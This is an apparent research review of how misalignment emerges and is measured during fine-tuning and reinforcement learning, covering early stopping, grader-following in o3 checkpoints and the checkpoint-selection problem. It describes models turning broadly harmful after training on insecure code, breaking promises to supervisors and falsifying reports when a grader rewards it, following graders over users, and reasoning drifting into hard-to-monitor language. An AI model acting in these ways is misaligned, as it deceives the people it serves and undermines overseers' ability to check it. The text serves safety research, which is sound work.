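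Fine-tuning on secure code did not have this effect, nor did fine-tuning on the same insecure code when the user had asked for it, for example to teach a class. Betley and colleagues therefore suspect that the model generalises from the apparent intent behind the answers. Emergent misalignment also differs from the loss of refusals, because these models still refuse most openly harmful requests.

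Early stopping works well only if the model learns the task before it becomes broadly harmful. This happens in some experiments, while in others the two develop together, depending on the training data and on how researchers measure progress on the task.

### The last safe checkpoints for insecure code

Schreiber and Goldstein tested GPT-4o and 12 open models with 4 billion to 671 billion parameters. They trained nearly all the open models on insecure code with two random seeds, and trained another copy of each on secure code. One epoch of 5,400 examples, in batches of 128, took about 43 steps.

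To measure misalignment, Schreiber and Goldstein wrote 240 unfinished sentences on subjects such as deception, violence and the pursuit of power. One began "If someone betrayed me after I trusted them, I would". DeepSeek-V3.1 completed it with "end the friendship" after training on secure code, and with a threat at gunpoint after training on insecure code. A judge model, Claude Haiku 4.5, scored three completions of each sentence from 0 to 10. They counted a run as misaligned if its average score was significantly lower than that of the matching run on secure code (p < 0.05).

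Only DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-235B were misaligned with both seeds. Three other models were misaligned with one seed, which makes seven affected runs. In each, Schreiber and Goldstein worked backwards from the end to find the latest checkpoint that did not differ significantly from its twin. They then calculated how much of the task the model had learned by that point:

$$\text{task progress} = 100 \times \frac{C_{\text{start}} - C_{\text{now}}}{C_{\text{start}} - C_{\text{end}}}$$

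C measures how secure the model's code is on held-out tasks. Progress of 100% means the checkpoint's code is as insecure as the finished model's.

| Model | Seed | Last safe step | Task learned (%) | Final alignment gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 100 | 8 | 93.3 | 3.06 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 200 | 8 | 100.0 | 4.42 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1-Base | 200 | 36 | 98.5 | 2.29 |
| Qwen3-235B | 100 | 24 | 96.6 | 1.02 |
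| Qwen3-235B | 200 | 12 | 75.1 | 1.21 |
| Qwen3-30B-Base | 200 | 32 | 100.0 | 1.00 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 200 | 28 | 87.2 | 2.06 |

On average, the models had learned 93% of the task at the last safe checkpoint, and in five of the seven runs they had learned at least 90%. Schreiber and Goldstein conclude that emergent misalignment comes from training for too long, and that early stopping can usually avoid it with little loss in task performance.

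The timing of safe checkpoints varies more than the paper's description suggests. The paper places them typically between steps 8 and 24, but three of the seven come later. Qwen3-235B was safe until step 24 with one seed and only until step 12 with the other, when it had learned 75.1% of the task. A developer who found a good stopping point in one run could therefore miss it in the next. The spacing of the checkpoints is unclear, because the paper gives it as five steps but every step in the table is a multiple of four.

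### How safe is a "safe" checkpoint?

A checkpoint can be less aligned than its twin without the difference being statistically significant. With seed 100, DeepSeek-V3.1-Base finished 1.34 points below its twin, but its scores were so noisy that this didn't count as misalignment (p = 0.205). Qwen3-235B's smaller gap of 1.02 points did count. With seed 200, the DeepSeek base model's final gap of 2.29 points had a p-value of 0.010, which implies a standard error of about 0.9. If its earlier checkpoints were equally noisy, a gap of up to about 1.7 points, three quarters of the final gap, would not have counted as misalignment at step 36.

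The significance test can also make gradual growth look like a late onset. Suppose the gap grows evenly from zero to one point over 40 steps, and the test detects only gaps above 0.6 points. Every checkpoint up to step 24 would count as safe, although the model had been getting worse from the start. Choosing the latest safe checkpoint makes this worse, because one lucky result late in a run is enough to make the onset look later. The best evidence for a real delay is the sharp turn after step 8 in DeepSeek-V3.1's run with seed 100.

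Schreiber and Goldstein also tested whether hostile instructions could bring out misalignment in the early-stopped models. When told to be evil, the early-stopped DeepSeek-V3.1 gave misaligned answers 45% of the time, compared with 36% for its secure twin and 74% for the fully trained model. Early stopping seems to have prevented most of the change in DeepSeek. The early-stopped Qwen3-235B was much closer to its fully trained version. Under three hostile or code-related instructions, it gave misaligned answers 43–48% of the time, compared with 52–53% for the fully trained model and 21–27% for the secure twin. Much of the change in Qwen had happened before the last "safe" checkpoint, but ordinary prompts didn't reveal it.

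The wording of the questions affects how much misalignment a test finds, even without hostile instructions. Betley and colleagues found that asking for answers formatted as Python code increased misalignment, including in models that had seemed unaffected. A checkpoint may therefore pass a test in plain English but fail one that looks more like its training data.

Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, argue that measured rates of emergent misalignment also depend on the choice of judge and scoring thresholds, and can include answers that are bad because the model has become less capable. Their benchmark measures eight kinds of behaviour separately, including deception, sycophancy and discrimination, using 3,202 test items. Models with nearly the same overall rate could differ greatly in their rates of individual behaviours. An onset time based on a single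 score may therefore be too late for some behaviours and too early for others.

The choice of judge is a concern in Schreiber and Goldstein's study too. When a second judge scored 100 of the completions, its scores differed from the first judge's by an average of 2.27 points. Some of that disagreement averages out over the 720 completions per model, but some onsets might still have come out earlier or later with the second judge.

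### Truthfulness and medical advice

Schreiber and Goldstein also tested the code-trained models on TruthfulQA, a set of questions designed to elicit common falsehoods. Truthfulness fell significantly in 13 runs, while scores on the alignment test fell significantly in seven. The average correlation with task progress was also higher for truthfulness (0.62) than for alignment (0.07).

In 11 of the 13 runs, stopping early avoided the loss of truthfulness, and the model had still learned an average of 99% of the task. In the other two, truthfulness fell before the model had learned much. The last safe checkpoint was step 3 for DeepSeek-V3.1-Base, with 5.9% of the task learned, and step 12 for Llama-3.1-70B, with none learned. Schreiber and Goldstein suggest that in such runs the model first learns something general, such as being deceptive, and that writing insecure code is one instance of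 it.

This doesn't seem to be a fixed property of those two models. With the other seed, DeepSeek-V3.1-Base was still safe after learning all of the task, and Llama-3.1-70B after learning 93.2% of it.

The DeepSeek base run that lost truthfulness early also counts as safe until step 36 in the table. Every checkpoint after step 3 was significantly less truthful than its secure twin, so a developer who monitored only the alignment test would have kept a checkpoint that had already lost truthfulness. Across all the code runs, 15 declined on at least one of the two tests, but only five declined on both.

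With medical data, misalignment appeared almost at once. Schreiber and Goldstein fine-tuned the 12 open models on reckless medical advice, and all 12 became misaligned. DeepSeek-V3.1-Base had no safe checkpoint. In the other 11 models, the last safe checkpoint came between steps 1 and 4, when the training loss had gone through an average of 38.6% of its total fall. The highest figure for any model was 72.4%, so none was still aligned by 90% of the fall.

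One reason may be that the alignment test asks about harm and human welfare, which overlap with the medical data. A model that has learned to give dangerous health advice could do badly on such questions even if its bad behaviour had not spread far beyond medicine. For this reason, Domingues and colleagues exclude test items that fall within the training domain. Applying their filter to the medical checkpoints would show how much of the early decline is emergent.

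Truthfulness held up better, falling in only seven of the 12 medically trained models. Four of those seven could complete at least 90% of their loss reduction before truthfulness fell.

### A lower learning rate for GPT-4o

OpenAI's fine-tuning service returns only the finished model, so Schreiber and Goldstein couldn't look for a safe checkpoint of GPT-4o. They tried to create checkpoints by training on one portion of the data at a time, but small portions produced no measurable change and large ones skipped over the transition.

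Lowering the learning rate alone, to 3% of the default, kept 97.7% of the task performance. The alignment gap shrank by 76.5%, from 2.38 points to 0.56, so some misalignment remained.

The result fits the idea that the model becomes misaligned after it learns the task, since a slower run might end before the misalignment develops. But a lower learning rate could also lead the model to a different solution, one with less misalignment at any level of task performance. Without checkpoints, the experiment can't distinguish between these explanations. Schreiber and Goldstein estimate that access to checkpoints would let developers remove 95–100% of GPT-4o's misalignment, but they extrapolate this from the open models.

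### Task score and training loss

To study timing, Betley and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct on either secure or insecure code, with five seeds for each, and tested the models every ten steps. The two groups began to differ in the security of their code before step 40, but they differed detectably on the alignment tests only after about step 40.

The order is the same as in most of Schreiber and Goldstein's code runs, yet Betley and colleagues doubt that early stopping would work. Their model kept improving at the task after step 40, so stopping there would mean worse task performance. The disagreement is partly about how much performance a developer is willing to give up.

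Misalignment began after similar amounts of data in the two runs. Betley and colleagues' run took at least 300 steps to cover 6,000 examples, so the model had trained on at most about 800 by step 40. DeepSeek-V3.1 had trained on 1,024 examples by step 8. In both cases, misalignment appeared in the first fifth of the run and was late only compared with when the model learned the task.

Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, compared misalignment with training loss instead of task score. In most of their runs, misalignment rose as the loss fell. They then fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on risky financial advice with 29 learning-rate schedules, some of which repeatedly raised and lowered the rate. No schedule gave clearly better alignment at a similar or lower loss. A few runs seemed better on both measures, but their advantage shrank as the researchers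 collected more answers, as it would if it came from chance.

These results seem to contradict the claim that models learn the task first, but both could be true because a task score can level off while the loss keeps falling. A model that already writes insecure code on nearly every request can still lower its loss by becoming more confident in that code. Misalignment could therefore follow the loss closely and still appear after the model has gained 93% of the task score.

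This also complicates the comparison between code and medical advice. Schreiber and Goldstein's 93% average for code is based on a task score, while the 38.6% for medical advice is based on training loss. Measuring both datasets both ways would show how much of the difference comes from the data.

### Which harmful behaviours come first?

Park, Chauhan and Liu (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment*, fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on medical and mathematical data with normal, mildly misaligned or strongly misaligned answers, and saved a checkpoint every two steps. A judge model scored each checkpoint separately on how much it made up facts (hallucination) and how much it tried to cause harm.

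In the runs with misaligned medical data, hallucination rose from step 2 and malicious behaviour from steps 14 to 16, after 3–4% of the run. Park and colleagues propose using hallucination as an early warning and put its lead at 18 to 22 checkpoints, which would be 36 to 44 steps. But the two onsets they report are only 12 to 14 steps apart, so the longer figure must measure something else. A developer who relied on this warning would have much less time before malicious behaviour began than the longer figure implies.

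Hallucination may also be part of the medical task, because training on wrong answers teaches a model to state false medical facts. If so, the observed order is another example of a model learning the task before it becomes broadly harmful. Rising hallucination can also be a false warning of malicious behaviour. In the mathematics runs, hallucination scores rose above 60 out of 100 while malicious behaviour stayed near zero.

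In 2025, Arnold and Lörch tried to separate the changes in a model's behaviour using order parameters, a physics term for quantities that track a transition between states. According to Schreiber and Goldstein's summary, changes in style and persona peaked first. The decline in alignment came last and accounted for only about 3% of the total change in behaviour. Schreiber and Goldstein also cite the work as placing this decline at 97% of training, much later than their own last safe checkpoints, which come about halfway through the run on average. Since the two figures add up to 100%, the second may be derived from the first and not be a separate measurement of timing.

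### The dispute over phase transitions

Some researchers describe the onset of emergent misalignment as a phase transition, an abrupt change from one state to another. In 2025, Edward Turner and colleagues reported such a change while training a very small adapter, a set of added weights that changes a model's behaviour while its original weights stay fixed. Partway through the run, the adapter's weights turned sharply in a new direction.

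Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, tried to reproduce this with Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct and risky financial advice. If v_t is the adapter's weights at step t, they measured the turn at each step as

$$\cos\big(v_{t-5} - v_t,\; v_{t+5} - v_t\big)$$

The measure is −1 when the weights move in a straight line and +1 when they reverse direction. Rao and colleagues found a spike around step 200, but it didn't coincide with a rise in misalignment. When they then trained the model on safe advice and again on risky advice, the spike did not recur. The measure rose and fell throughout, whether the model was becoming more aligned or less.

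Part of this evidence is weaker than it looks, because the spike occurred in runs with the smallest possible adapter, while the misalignment scores Rao and colleagues compare it with came from runs with a larger one. They also tested only one model, so sharp turns may still occur in others. But their results show that such a turn isn't a dependable sign of misalignment.

Rao and colleagues also found that an apparently sudden recovery was mostly an artefact of answer length. At first, just 40 examples of safe advice seemed to realign the model, and later training on risky advice hardly affected it. But the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones, and once the lengths were similar, the model could become misaligned again.

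Scoring methods can also create an apparent jump in misalignment. Many studies count an answer as misaligned if a judge gives it less than 30 points out of 100. If a model's scores fell steadily during training, the measured misalignment rate would stay at zero as they dropped from 90 to 40, then climb quickly as they passed 30.

Betley and colleagues also used a more gradual measure, the log-probability of the model picking a harmful choice over a harmless one. It changed rapidly from the beginning in both the secure and the insecure runs. After about step 40, it kept rising steadily in the insecure runs but levelled off or fell in the secure ones, so the two seem to have diverged gradually rather than in a sudden jump.

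*Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* compares the pattern to *grokking*, in which a network first memorises its training data and generalises only after much longer training. Removing weight decay tends to delay grokking, but it made no difference here, and the log-probability levelled off after one epoch. The paper's supplement still calls the change a distinct kind of phase transition, although neither test shows that it was abrupt.

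Internal changes may be useful for monitoring even if they are gradual. In *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning*, Nghiem, Ho and colleagues (2026) measured how far four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters had moved along seven internal directions, for traits such as honesty and power-seeking. They used these measurements to predict when more than 6% of a model's answers would be misaligned. In 20 of 24 dangerous runs, the warning came at or before the checkpoint where the model passed 6%. This count includes warnings at the same checkpoint, so it doesn't show how much notice a developer would usually get.

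In two of the models, training on harmless mathematics moved the internal state in nearly the same direction as training on bad medical advice, but less far. This suggests that distance matters as well as direction, and distance can grow without a sharp transition.

### Misalignment that returns with longer training

*BLOCK-EM* shows that a model can learn most of a harmful task without becoming broadly misaligned. Training Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to give incorrect financial advice normally caused it to give misaligned answers to 40% of unrelated prompts. The method identifies 20 internal features that can both cause and reverse this behaviour, then penalises the model for strengthening them in the harmful direction. Across six kinds of training data, one setting of the penalty reduced emergent misalignment by 93% over one epoch, while performance on the narrow task fell by only about 4%.

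Misalignment returned in later epochs even when the researchers froze the layers after the penalised one, so changes in those layers weren't needed to bring it back. Restoring the original model's activity at the penalised layer removed the misalignment, which showed that the cause was at that layer or earlier. The researchers then searched the penalised layer again and found other features that could produce the same behaviour. Penalising both sets of features kept misalignment lower.

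This return differs from the late onset in ordinary runs. Without a penalty, Betley and colleagues' model had already levelled off after one epoch. In the *BLOCK-EM* runs, the extra epochs allowed the model to reach, by another route, a solution it would have reached sooner without the penalty.

*Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard* reports that models can learn to be harmful only within the narrow task, but that being harmful in general is a more stable and efficient solution. This would explain why longer training brings misalignment back, but not, on its own, why misalignment should come after the task. An easier solution might be expected to appear first, as it did with the medical data. For insecure code, a model may be able to learn most of the task from surface patterns in the code before the general solution gives it any advantage. Testing DeepSeek-V3.1 at every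 step between 1 and 12, with several seeds and a measure that doesn't depend on a threshold, would show whether that early stage is real.

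## What changes in a model over a long reinforcement learning run?

The fine-tuning runs that produce emergent misalignment are short and train the model on a harmful task from the start. Developers also train their most capable models in much longer reinforcement learning runs, often rewarding correct answers in mathematics or working programs. During these runs, some of a model's tendencies shift gradually while its task scores rise. Most of these trends have no observed peak, unlike the gold reward curves in training against a reward model. An earlier checkpoint may therefore have less of an unwanted tendency, but it is also less capable.

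### Following the grader

The most detailed evidence concerns reward-seeking, in which a model considers what its grader rewards and acts accordingly. The grader is the automated process that scores the model's outputs. Reward hacking, by contrast, means getting a high score through actions the designers did not intend. Meinke (2026), in *Alex Meinke's Shortform*, describes a model that could rig a program's tests but refrains because a grader would probably catch it. This model is reward-seeking but not reward hacking, since it does what its designers wanted.

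A reward-seeking model and one that follows its developers' intentions behave identically whenever the grader rewards the intended behaviour. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) separated the two by changing what a model believes about its grader. The experiments used four checkpoints from a reinforcement learning run of OpenAI's reasoning model o3. The run was meant to improve capabilities and included no safety training.

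For each test, the researchers generated thousands of documents, such as news articles and internal memos, about a world in which the grader prefers one style of code and another party prefers the opposite. They fine-tuned one copy of the checkpoint on these documents and a second copy on documents with the two preferences swapped. They didn't put the preferences in the prompt, because the model might treat them as false or detect that it was being tested.

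If *f* is a feature of the code, G the grader and D the other party, the measure is

$$\text{gap} = R(G_f,\, D_{\neg f}) - R(G_{\neg f},\, D_f)$$

R is the share of programs that have the feature after fine-tuning on documents with the preferences in brackets. If 80% of programs use double quotes when the grader prefers them and the users prefer single quotes, and 30% do when the preferences are reversed, the gap is 50 points. A positive gap means the model follows the grader more than the users. Højmark and colleagues averaged the gaps in log-odds because a rate near 0% or 100% has little room to move. On that scale, a rise from 50% to 73% counts as much as one from 88% to 95%.

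The experiment used three neutral choices of coding style and four parties: the grader, users, OpenAI's leadership, and a fictional EU regulation that served as a control. Testing every pair of parties in both directions on each choice required 36 fine-tuned copies of each checkpoint.

On average across 14 sets of coding tasks, the gap in the grader's favour grew from the early to the late checkpoints, whichever party the grader was paired with. Gaps between the other parties changed comparatively little. The increase was clearest on short Python problems and on a task called Broken Promises, where it was nearly continuous across the four checkpoints. It was smaller on longer programming exercises and on coding tasks that included a moral dilemma, and for some pairings there it was uncertain or slightly negative.

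### Honesty that depends on the grader

In Broken Promises, the model has to promise a supervisor not to use an editing tool that it needs to finish the task. For this test, the documents described either a grader that rewards finishing the task and leaders who want honesty, or the reverse. The table shows how often the model broke its promise.

| Checkpoint | Grader rewards finishing the task (%) | Grader rewards honesty (%) | Gap (points) |
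|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40 | 24 | 16 |
| Late | 87 | 9 | 78 |

The late checkpoint can look more or less honest than the early one, depending on what both believe the grader rewards. Promise-breaking falls from 24% to 9% between the two checkpoints if they believe the grader rewards honesty, but rises from 40% to 87% if they believe it rewards finishing the task. A developer who tested only the first case would see a safety metric improve during training. The same pattern appeared on a second task, in which the model is under pressure to falsify reports to a regulator.

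The late checkpoint broke its promise about as often before the document training as after it was trained on documents saying that the grader rewards finishing the task, so those documents didn't make it dishonest. The opposite documents made it much more honest, even though they also said that OpenAI's leadership wanted the task finished.

### How solid is the o3 trend?

Højmark and colleagues found that the results were not adequately explained by a later checkpoint absorbing the documents better, or reasoning for longer and so being more likely to recall them. Either would make its behaviour depend more on the documents without any increase in reward-seeking. The gaps between the other parties also changed only slightly, which counts against these explanations, since better recall should have widened those gaps too if the model had any preference between those parties.

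Højmark and colleagues also tested the method on models with known tendencies. They trained three versions of gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI: one to please users, one to please the grader and one to please OpenAI's leadership. The method mostly identified the right party. But on three of four sets of tasks, the version trained to please users still slightly favoured the grader, which they attribute to its weak training. In a separate test, they used models that Redwood Research, a safety organisation, had trained to reward-hack. The average gap on one style choice was 86 points for the reward-hacking version of gpt-oss-120b and 33 for the original. For another model, Kimi K2.5, the gaps were 15 and 2 points.

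Reinforcement learning doesn't seem to increase reward-seeking in every model. vigji (2026), in *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, tried to reproduce the trend with Olmo 3, an open model with published checkpoints from before and after reinforcement learning, and didn't find it. The effect may need a longer or more varied run than Olmo's, or the documents may have changed Olmo's beliefs less.

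*Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026), a shorter account of the o3 study, cites some related evidence from a second company. Anthropic's report on Claude Fable 5 found that during training the model increasingly tracked whether its environment could be exploited for reward. This shows that the model was aware of the grader, but not that it follows the grader against its users.

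Reading a model's reasoning is a less reliable way to follow the trend. OpenAI found that by the end of the o3 run, the model's reasoning about oversight was sometimes so elaborate that it was hard to tell whether the model thought it was in training. But on tests aimed at reward-seeking, two o3 checkpoints reasoned openly about graders in 30–32% of transcripts, so counting such transcripts would have shown almost no difference between the checkpoints.

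### Reasoning that becomes harder to read

The language a model reasons in can also drift. Reasoning models write a chain of thought before they answer, and after reinforcement learning this text sometimes contains odd or apparently meaningless wording. In *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training*, Koller (2026) studied reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), which uses an automatic check of the answer as the reward. Koller proved that optimising for this reward permits unlimited drift, while supervised fine-tuning does not. In experiments, the drift arose when the task was new to the model and the base model could not already produce the required behaviour.

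One likely reason is that checking only the final answer rewards clear and garbled reasoning equally when they reach the same result, so nothing corrects wording that drifts from ordinary language. Supervised fine-tuning, by contrast, keeps the wording close to that of its training examples.

Koller also proved that limiting the drift limits the expected reward, and concluded that developers can't make such reasoning easier to monitor without harming performance. How much this matters in practice depends on the size of the loss, and a mild limit might keep the reasoning readable while reducing performance only slightly.

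### The Price equation

Reinforcement learning can spread a trait that has no effect on the reward. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (Soubki, Tan and Cranmer, 2026) compares this to selective breeding. In a Soviet experiment that began in 1959, foxes bred only for tameness also developed floppy ears and spotted coats within a few generations.

They describe the process with the Price equation, which George Price published in 1970 to track the average value of a trait from one generation to the next. Here the population consists of all the answers that a model might give to a set of prompts, and each training step produces a new generation. The equation uses three quantities:

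- The trait score *s* measures how much of the trait an answer has.
- The trait level *T* is the average of *s* over the model's answers.
- The weight ω is an answer's probability after the step divided by its probability before.

The average of ω over the old answers is always 1, because probabilities add up to 1 both before and after the step. The change in the trait level is

$$\Delta T = \underbrace{\text{Cov}(\omega, s)}_{\text{selection}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}[\omega\,\Delta s]}_{\text{transmission}}$$

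The covariance is positive if answers with more of the trait tend to gain probability. The transmission term covers Δs, the change in the score of the same answer. It is zero for any trait that can be read from the text, since a flattering answer is equally flattering whichever checkpoint produced it. It can be nonzero for a trait measured inside the network, because training can change the internal activity that accompanies the same words.

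Suppose a model answers mathematics questions and the reward depends only on whether the answer is correct. The trait is mentioning the grader in the reasoning. It doesn't help, but it is more common in long reasoning, which is also more often correct. With invented numbers, one training step might look like this:

| Kind of answer | Trait score *s* | Share before (%) | Weight ω | Share after (%) |
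|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, mentions the grader | 1 | 30 | 1.2 | 36 |
| Correct, no mention | 0 | 20 | 1.2 | 24 |
| Wrong, mentions the grader | 1 | 10 | 0.8 | 8 |
| Wrong, no mention | 0 | 40 | 0.8 | 32 |

The share of correct answers rises from 50% to 60%, and the share that mention the grader rises from 40% to 44%. The covariance gives the same result:

$$\mathbb{E}[\omega s] - \mathbb{E}[\omega]\,\mathbb{E}[s] = (0.30 \times 1.2 + 0.10 \times 0.8) - 1 \times 0.40 = 0.04$$

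If 40% of both correct and wrong answers had mentioned the grader, the share of all answers mentioning it would have stayed at 40%. If further steps keep favouring correct answers in the same way, that share can't rise above 60%, the share among correct answers at the start.

A trait levels off when the covariance falls to zero and declines if the covariance turns negative. A safety trait could rise and then decline if it accompanies good answers early in a run but hinders better ones later.

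### How well does the equation track real runs?

Soubki and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, a very small language model, on multiple-choice arithmetic for 100 steps. Each prompt included a suggested answer, correct in a fixed share of cases, and the reward depended only on whether the model's answer was correct. They then measured how often the model switched to a wrong answer because the prompt suggested it.

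When at least half the training hints were correct, the model ended up following almost every wrong hint. When hints were correct 10% or 25% of the time, or there were no hints, the effect ended near zero. This makes sense with four options, because a random hint is right 25% of the time. The total change estimated from the Price equation was within 3.3 percentage points of the measured change in every condition.

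However, a model that struggles with arithmetic can earn more reward by copying a hint that is right half the time than by guessing, so following hints is a poor example of a trait that merely accompanies success. The foxes' floppy ears are a better example, because the ears did nothing to make the foxes tame.

The second experiment is closer to the fox case. Soubki and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-2B-Base on school mathematics for 20 steps and tracked 15 internal features. Features that were more active in correct answers at the start generally became more active, and those more active in wrong answers generally became less active. The equation's estimates of the change at each step correlated at 0.98 with the measured changes, with a slope of 1.02. A perfect match would give 1 for both.

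These features levelled off after three to five steps, while accuracy on the training questions kept improving. In the invented example, the trait would have kept spreading for as long as accuracy rose. A trait's relation to reward can therefore change quickly, and its correlation with reward at the start of a run is a poor predictor of how far the trait will spread.

The equation follows from the definitions of its terms, so it must hold whatever moves the probabilities. Its close fit therefore doesn't show that correlation with reward caused the changes. The experiments show that a sample of answers is enough to estimate the terms accurately. The estimates also need the weights ω, which can't be calculated until the next checkpoint exists. So Soubki and colleagues present the equation as a way to account for past changes, and say that forecasting would need further assumptions.

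In the second experiment, they also kept the transmission term at zero by training only the layers after the one they measured. In an ordinary run all the layers may change, which would make the term harder to estimate.

The equation doesn't apply directly to the o3 trend, because reward-seeking can't be scored from a single answer. To measure it, Højmark and colleagues had to compare two copies of a model with opposite beliefs. Researchers could instead score something visible, such as reasoning about the grader, but that would miss reward-seeking that a model doesn't put into words.

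### Why might reward-seeking be selected?

Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues, describes a related framework called Trait Selection Decomposition. The framework is meant to measure which training pressures make a trait more common. Such measurements would give researchers a shared way to test the mostly qualitative arguments now made about these changes.

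*Physics of RL*, an essay on LessWrong, uses a simple mathematical model to argue that more varied training makes reward-seeking more likely to emerge. If a run contains 100 equally common kinds of task, about 1% of the training reinforces a habit that helps with only one kind, while all of it can reinforce reasoning about the grader. In the essay's model, reward-seeking can dominate even if it is very rare at the start, as long as the training is varied enough. This would fit a large run like o3's. A direct test would train one copy of a model on a few kinds of task and another copy on many, for the same length of time, and compare how much each follows its grader.

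### The missing curves

Few labs publish safety measurements for successive checkpoints of their large runs. The main o3 comparison covers four checkpoints, and the honesty tests cover only two. With two points, a steady rise looks the same as a rise followed by a partial fall. Outsiders can run their own tests on Olmo's published checkpoints, but vigji also compared only the model before and after reinforcement learning.

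Højmark et al. and Soubki et al. both recommend testing for unwanted traits throughout training. One obstacle is compute, since the full set of style tests needs 36 fine-tuned copies of every checkpoint. A developer could frequently run a smaller version with one style choice and only the grader and users, which needs two copies per checkpoint. The full set could then be saved for points where the gap starts to change.

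## How should a checkpoint be chosen when metrics peak at different times?

Choosing a checkpoint is easy if every metric peaks at the same step. But if the task score is still rising after refusals have begun to weaken, the choice depends on how much each metric matters and whether the differences between checkpoints are larger than the measurement error.

### Early stopping as a procedure

Prechelt (1998), in *Early Stopping*, sets out the textbook version:

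1. Set aside part of the training data, such as a third, as a validation set.
2. Train on the rest, and measure the validation error at regular intervals, such as every fifth epoch.
3. Stop as soon as the error is higher than at the previous check.
4. Keep the weights from that previous check.

This works if the validation error falls smoothly to a single low point and then rises, but real curves are bumpier. Prechelt shows one with 16 local minima before severe overfitting began at about epoch 400. The first deep minimum was at epoch 45 and the lowest at epoch 205.

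Most versions therefore wait before stopping. *Early stopping*, a set of university lecture slides by Khapra, describes a common form with a setting called patience. With a patience of *p*, training stops when the validation error has not improved for *p* steps, and the developer keeps the model from before those steps. Prechelt tested a similar rule that stops training after several rises in a row. The two rules can give different results on a noisy curve. Suppose the lowest error so far is 10.0 and the next four checks give 10.4, 10.3, 10.5 and 10.4. With a patience of four checks, training stops because none of them beat 10.0. Under a rule that requires two successive rises, training would continue.

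Another of Prechelt's rules looks at the size of the rise. If E(t) is the validation error at epoch t, training stops when

$$100\left(\frac{E(t)}{\min_{t' \le t} E(t')} - 1\right)$$

exceeds a threshold, such as 5%. A variant divides this by how fast the training error is still falling, since a network that is learning quickly has a better chance of recovering. Whichever rule ends the run, the developer keeps the weights with the lowest validation error so far, which requires only one extra saved copy.

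Prechelt compared 14 versions of these stopping rules on 1,296 runs of small networks. Slower rules reduced the error on new data by about 4% on average but took about four times as long. In 59% of runs, the fastest rule reached the lowest validation error found by any of the 14, and the slowest did so in 80%. A developer who can finish the run can avoid the problem by saving checkpoints throughout and choosing one afterwards.

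The validation set can be small if robustness declines steeply. Rice and colleagues used 1,000 held-out CIFAR-10 images to choose a checkpoint with 46.9% robust error on the test set, compared with 46.7% for the best checkpoint. With 1,000 images, an error rate near 47% has a standard error of about 1.6 points. In their main CIFAR-10 run, robust error rose 8.2 points from its minimum, so a validation set of this size could easily detect the increase.

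### How checkpoint choice changed a research conclusion

TRADES, a form of adversarial training with a separate loss term for unaltered images, once looked like a large improvement over plain adversarial training. Its developers reported 43.4% robust error on CIFAR-10, compared with the 54.2% that Mądry and colleagues had reported for the plain method.

When Rice and colleagues ran TRADES to the end, its robust error rose from 44.1% at the best checkpoint to 50.6%, so the published result had relied on an early checkpoint. They then picked the best checkpoint from a run of plain adversarial training on the same kind of network. Its robust error was 42.3% under the attack used in the TRADES evaluation. Under their slightly stronger version, it was 43.2%, compared with 45.0% for the TRADES model. They chose the plain checkpoint using the test set, which slightly understates its error, but sampling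 error on 10,000 images is far too small to explain an improvement of about ten points over the earlier figure.

TRADES may still have an advantage. Pang and colleagues point out that its code already stopped training one epoch after the first cut in the learning rate, and that Rice and colleagues had also used a larger weight decay. The table shows the results when Pang and colleagues trained both methods on the same network with each weight decay, with robust accuracy measured under AutoAttack.

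| Method | Weight decay | Clean accuracy (%) | Robust accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain adversarial training | 0.0002 | 86.14 | 48.72 |
| TRADES | 0.0002 | 84.50 | 50.94 |
| Plain adversarial training | 0.0005 | 86.07 | 52.19 |
| TRADES | 0.0005 | 84.04 | 53.83 |

Plain training with the larger weight decay beats TRADES with the smaller one by about 1.3 points. With equal weight decay, TRADES is 1.6 to 2.2 points more robust but 1.6 to 2.0 points less accurate on unaltered images. TRADES therefore seems to give up some accuracy for its remaining advantage in robustness, which looks much smaller than it did in the original figures.

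Research on domain generalisation, which trains models to work on data from unfamiliar sources, has had the same difficulty. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) argues that a training method is incomplete unless it includes a rule for choosing its settings and checkpoints. According to *An Empirical Framework for Domain Generalization in Clinical Settings* (2021), Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz found that most of the reported gains on Colored MNIST vanished when researchers stopped using the test data to make these choices. Colored MNIST is a popular benchmark of handwritten digits whose colour is a misleading clue to the answer.

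Choosing a checkpoint on test data sometimes makes little difference. *Do You Really Need a GPU to Guard Your LLM?* (2025) checked this for a classifier that detects jailbreaks, hate speech and other unwanted text. Across six tasks, the checkpoint with the best validation score scored at most 0.019 lower on the test set, on a scale from 0 to 1, than the checkpoint with the best test score. But researchers can only find out that the difference is small if they also choose a checkpoint on separate data.

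### Three rules for several metrics

With one metric, the best checkpoint is the one with the best score. With two or more, the developer needs a rule for combining them. Take an invented fine-tuning run with six checkpoints, each with a task score and the share of harmful requests it refuses:

| Step | Task score (%) | Refusal rate (%) | Refuses at least 95% | Equal-weight average | On the Pareto front |
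|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 60 | 99 | Yes | 79.5 | Yes |
| 200 | 70 | 97 | Yes | 83.5 | Yes |
| 300 | 78 | 96 | Yes | 87.0 | Yes |
| 400 | 77 | 93 | No | 85.0 | No |
| 500 | 84 | 91 | No | 87.5 | Yes |
| 600 | 86 | 80 | No | 83.0 | Yes |

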